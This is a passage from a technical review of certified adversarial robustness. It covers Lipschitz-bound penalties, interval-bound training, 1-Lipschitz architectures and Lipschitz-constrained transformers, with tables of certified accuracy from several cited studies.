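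For deeper networks, Husain and Balle limit the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights to at most B. The lower bound then becomes c·√n/(2B)^m for m layers. With a million points and B = 1, it falls below 1 by the tenth layer. The theorem thus doesn't rule out deep networks that are smooth on generic data, but it doesn't show that they exist or that training finds them.

Bubeck and Sellke later showed, under certain assumptions, that fitting data smoothly requires many more parameters than just fitting it. Frei and colleagues point out that extra parameters aren't sufficient, because their theorem applies to KKT points of networks of any width. On 20 orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1, even an exact verifier could therefore certify a radius of only about 0.22 for the averaged ReLU network, however wide it is. Other networks for the same data allow a radius of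 nearly 0.71.

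## Training with the bound in the loss

Gradient descent keeps some norms small, but not the ones that are multiplied and added to compute certificates. One can include those norms directly in the training loss. How much the weights then change, and how much accuracy drops, indicates what ordinary training lacks.

### Penalizing the product of layer norms

Kuang and colleagues minimize

data loss + λ·‖Wₖ‖₂⋯‖W₁‖₂,

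with λ = 0.01. Training thus lowers the same number that later serves as the certificate. One objection is that this number can be far above the true Lipschitz constant, so penalizing it might restrict the network much more than necessary. Kuang and colleagues reply that the slack isn't fixed. A large network can usually compute much the same function with other weights, and the penalty selects weights for which the product is small.

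They tried several penalties on their MNIST network with cosine and sine activations. Certified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the certificate fails.

| Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio | Certified error at radius ⅛ | Certified error at radius ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 59 | 3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Squared Frobenius norms | 36 | 18 | 2.0 | 31% | 100% |
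| Spectral norms, added | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 5.4% | 87% |
| Spectral norms, multiplied | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 3.3% | 32% |

The penalty on the product cost no accuracy. Test error was 1.41%, compared with 1.70% without a penalty.

Kuang and colleagues computed the lower bounds by searching for the steepest pair of inputs with a gradient-based optimizer and keeping the best of 20 runs. The true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the lower bound, so the product of the penalized network is at most about 10% above the true constant.

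Most of the improvement came from a smoother function rather than a tighter bound. The upper bound fell 33-fold. Removing all the original slack would account for a factor of at most 3.2, so the true constant fell by a factor of at least 10. The certified radii, which also depend on the scores, support this. Without a penalty, certified error is about 14% at a radius of 1/32. With the penalty on the product, it reaches 14% at a radius between 1/4 and 1/2, which is 8 to 16 times as large.

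Even this nearly exact bound leaves many images uncertified. At radius ½, attacks raise the penalized network's error to only 4.9%, but its certified error is 32%. An exact global constant would lengthen each certified radius by at most about 10%. The rest of the gap arises because the certificate uses the network's steepest slope anywhere for every image, and because attacks can miss adversarial inputs.

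The tightness doesn't depend on the absolute-value activation. With ReLUs, the same penalty gave an upper bound of 6.4 and a lower bound of 5.9, compared with 5.0 and 4.9 for absolute values, although certified error at radius ½ was 46% rather than 22%. The corresponding penalty for the ℓ∞ norm worked less well. It reduced the upper bound from 20,649 to 152 and the ratio from 83 to 3.4, but the certificate still failed for about 80% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/32.

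Kuang and colleagues tested the penalty only on Iris and MNIST, in networks with at most two hidden layers. Their results don't show whether it keeps the product tight in deep networks or on harder data.

### Why the penalty flattens the spectrum

In the penalized network, the singular values of each weight matrix crowd near the largest one. This is the opposite of low effective rank.

This happens because the derivative of the spectral norm with respect to W is u₁v₁ᵀ, a rank-one matrix. The penalty pushes down only the largest singular value, so the data loss can raise the others without increasing the penalty if that improves the fit. Once another singular value equals the largest, the penalty acts on both.

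To see how this differs from other penalties, suppose a matrix is fitted to a target with singular values 3, 2 and 1, with squared error as the loss. Each penalty below is just strong enough to lower the matrix's spectral norm to 1.75.

| Penalty | Singular values | Stable rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Spectral norm | 1.75, 1.75, 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 1.75, 1.17, 0.58 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
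| Nuclear norm | 1.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

All three penalties give the same certificate, but the fit is best with the flattest spectrum and worst with the nuclear norm, which favours low rank. If the goal is a small product of layer norms, favouring low rank worsens the fit without lowering the bound.

Flat spectra don't tighten interval bounds, however. Orthogonal layers have the flattest spectrum possible, yet with five random orthogonal layers of width 500, the IBP box is about 100,000 times too wide. Tight intervals require a different change to the weights.

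### Interval bounds in the loss

Interval training replaces the score differences in the loss with their worst-case IBP bounds over a box around each training input. The loss is low only if IBP certifies the training examples or comes close to doing so.

The network h₁ − 0.9h₂, whose two hidden neurons both equal the input x, shows how training with the bound in the loss removes slack. Changing the outgoing weights to 1 − s and −0.9 + s leaves the output at 0.1x, so the ordinary loss is the same for every s. But for s between 0 and 0.9, the IBP radius on [−1, 1] is 1.9 − 2s, so the interval loss falls as s grows. At s = 0.9 the second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, and tightness has risen from 0.05 to 1.

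Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, in deep linear networks, a gradient step on the loss that the box adds to the ordinary loss does not lower tightness to first order. Their theorem assumes that tightness is equal for all input-output pairs and that the exact radii are much less sensitive to the weights, in relative terms, than the IBP radii. The two-neuron example violates the second assumption, because its exact radius has 19 times the relative sensitivity of its IBP radius. A small gradient step that shrinks the IBP radius in this example still raises tightness, so the effect also occurs outside the cases that the theorem covers.

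In experiments on CIFAR-10, tightness rose with the radius used in interval training and reached 0.98 for a three-layer convolutional network. Mao and colleagues also compared four training methods on a four-layer network, using their own results for SABR and IBP and published accuracies for the others:

| Method | Radius | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
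| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

COLT doesn't use interval bounds. IBP-R adds them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates only a small box that an attack selects within the full one. SABR's training loss is therefore not a true upper bound on the worst case. The certificates are still valid, because a separate verifier produces them after training.

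At both radii, accuracy falls as tightness rises. One likely reason is that tight intervals constrain most of the signs in a product of layers, which rules out most of the functions the network could otherwise compute.

Certification doesn't require very high tightness. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033. Plain interval training scores about 15 points lower in ordinary accuracy and 11 points lower in certified accuracy. A strong verifier can track the cancellation between neurons when few neurons are undecided, and Mao and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% undecided for the networks and radii common in this field. At 8/255, the networks with tight intervals have the highest certified accuracy, but SABR matches interval training's certified accuracy and has six points more ordinary accuracy. In another experiment at 2/255, shrinking SABR's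 box to 40% of the full radius lowered tightness below 0.5 and improved both kinds of accuracy.

Extra width also helps. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network with IBP-R raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 60.9% to 62.0%, and ordinary accuracy from 78.4% to 80.5%. Under interval training, networks with more than seven layers fit the training set worse, even though they had more parameters.

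### Why a tighter bound can train worse

Methods that train with interval bounds have consistently outperformed those that use more precise relaxations, even though one would expect a tighter bound to give a better training loss. Jovanović and colleagues studied this paradox in 2022 and, as Mao and colleagues report, found that more precise bounds lead to harder optimization problems.

CROWN's rule for the lower line shows one way this can happen. Take the output −ReLU(y), whose true maximum is 0. If the computed interval for y is [−1, 1.01], the rule gives slope 1 and an upper bound of 1. If the interval is [−1.01, 1], it gives slope 0 and an upper bound of 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore remove the whole error, but the gradient does not reflect the jump. The IBP bound is 0 in both cases, and in general it changes continuously with the weights.

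A bound that is good for checking a trained network isn't necessarily good for training one, because training depends on whether gradient descent can reduce the bound as well as on how tight it is.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Some methods fix the Lipschitz bound before training by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whereas a penalty on the bound does not determine its final value. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), groups methods by whether they act on the loss, the weights or the optimizer.

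The earliest approach adds the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F² for each layer, which is zero when the layer's singular values all equal 1. A gradient step of suitable size on this penalty changes each singular value σ to

σ·(1 + ½(1 − σ²)).

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. The data loss pulls the weights away again, however, so the limit holds only approximately.

Most later methods compute the weights from unrestricted parameters in a way that guarantees the limit. For example, for any square matrix θ, the difference A = θ − θᵀ gives an orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Another design builds the activation into the layer:

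x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀDW/‖W‖₂², where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for the others. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot increase the length of a change to its input.

Replacing ReLU can also tighten the bound. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of neurons and passes on both values. With MaxMin, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x|. The first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output row (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. The product of the layer norms is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|, whereas with one hidden layer of ReLUs the product is at least 2.

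These guarantees make training slower. In a convolutional layer with c channels, an ordinary convolution takes time proportional to c², but most of the methods that Prach and colleagues compare also transform the weights, which takes time proportional to c³. After training, one can usually store the transformed weights and skip this step.

A known and tight Lipschitz limit isn't enough for useful certificates, since one can give any Lipschitz network a constant of 1 by dividing its outputs by a large number. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that training must also enlarge the score gap g, for example with the loss

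max(0, √2·L·ε − g),

which is zero once the certificate covers the radius ε.

In ordinary training, the logistic loss can fall because the weights grow, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. When the Lipschitz bound L is fixed, the score gap at x is at most √2·L times the distance from x to the decision boundary, so the loss at x can fall past a certain point only if the boundary moves away from x.

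### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results found for deterministic Lipschitz certificates. Its network mixes channels with orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions, and takes absolute values of some neurons. Each of these steps preserves the length of almost every small change to its input. The product of the layers' norms is therefore exactly the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network before the final pooling and classification layers.

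The optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by rotations instead of adding a gradient step. In large networks each rotation is small, and Hu and colleagues approximate it with a few matrix multiplications. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
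|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The generated images come from a diffusion model and add to the training data. Without them, the best earlier network in the comparison, BRONet from 2025, certified 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. On ImageNet at radius 1, the best earlier result in the comparison was 14.2%.

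These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those for interval training, because an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two levels.

The two ImageNet rows are for separately trained networks. The one that Hu and colleagues trained for the larger radius is 16 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images.

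Their figures date from January 2026. In May, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claimed state-of-the-art certified accuracy for a network with internal randomness and a Lipschitz bound of 2.

### Transformers under a Lipschitz limit

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a transformer's architecture must change before its Lipschitz constant can be bounded. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) rescales the attention scores, removes layer normalization, and replaces the skip connection x + block(x) with a weighted average of x and block(x). If each block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum allows a change in the input to double at every block, growing about 17-million-fold over 24 blocks, while the average prevents it from growing.

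They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. After every training step, they brought the norms of the weight matrices back below a fixed limit.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
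| None, standard architecture | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

When training with the bound in the loss yields a useful bound, the model's accuracy is little more than half that of the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy requires four times as much data, and the resulting bound certifies nothing.

The true Lipschitz constant of the most accurate constrained model could be far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the constrained model operates far from the worst case. But small activations on real text don't limit the slope on other inputs, and without a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, we can't tell how loose the upper bound is.

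In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses with smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. This fits Muon's implicit bias towards small spectral norms, although the runs also used explicit constraints. Such constraints are stricter with Muon because each of its updates has a known spectral norm. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step adds at most η to a layer's spectral norm, while weight decay subtracts ηλ‖W‖₂, so a norm that starts below 1/λ can't exceed it.

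According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A small nudge or a different solution

On small problems, ordinary training seems to need only a small change to produce good bounds. Adding one term to the loss gives the MNIST network a nearly exact bound and a lower test error. Newhouse and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 7,619 and the other with a bound of 15.2. They also trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline, though that baseline may be poorly tuned. In these cases, much smoother networks existed that were no less accurate, but gradient descent on the ordinary loss did not reach them.

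However, the resulting networks are very different from ordinary ones. The true Lipschitz constant of the MNIST network fell at least tenfold, and its singular values moved away from low rank. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, tightness is 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after interval training, and a value that high requires most of the cancellation between paths to disappear. Hu and colleagues report that even Lipschitz layers that don't have to be orthogonal become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. Ordinary training doesn't seem to stop just short of a certifiable network. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself enlarge the certificates much, because nothing in ordinary training moves the decision boundary away from the data.

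Training with the bound in the loss also lowers accuracy on harder tasks, though not on MNIST. It isn't clear how much of this drop is unavoidable. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide, and ordinary accuracy rose too. Part of the drop may therefore occur because the networks are still too small. For transformers, part of it may occur because the bound is computed crudely, which forces the weights to be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant requires.

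On balance, the evidence suggests that certifiability requires a different kind of solution from the one ordinary training finds, even when a small change to the loss is enough to reach it. A more direct test would start from an ordinarily trained network, add the penalty and measure how far the weights and the function have to move before the certificate becomes useful. Kuang, Newhouse, Hu and their colleagues all applied their constraints from the beginning of training, so their experiments compare only the final networks.
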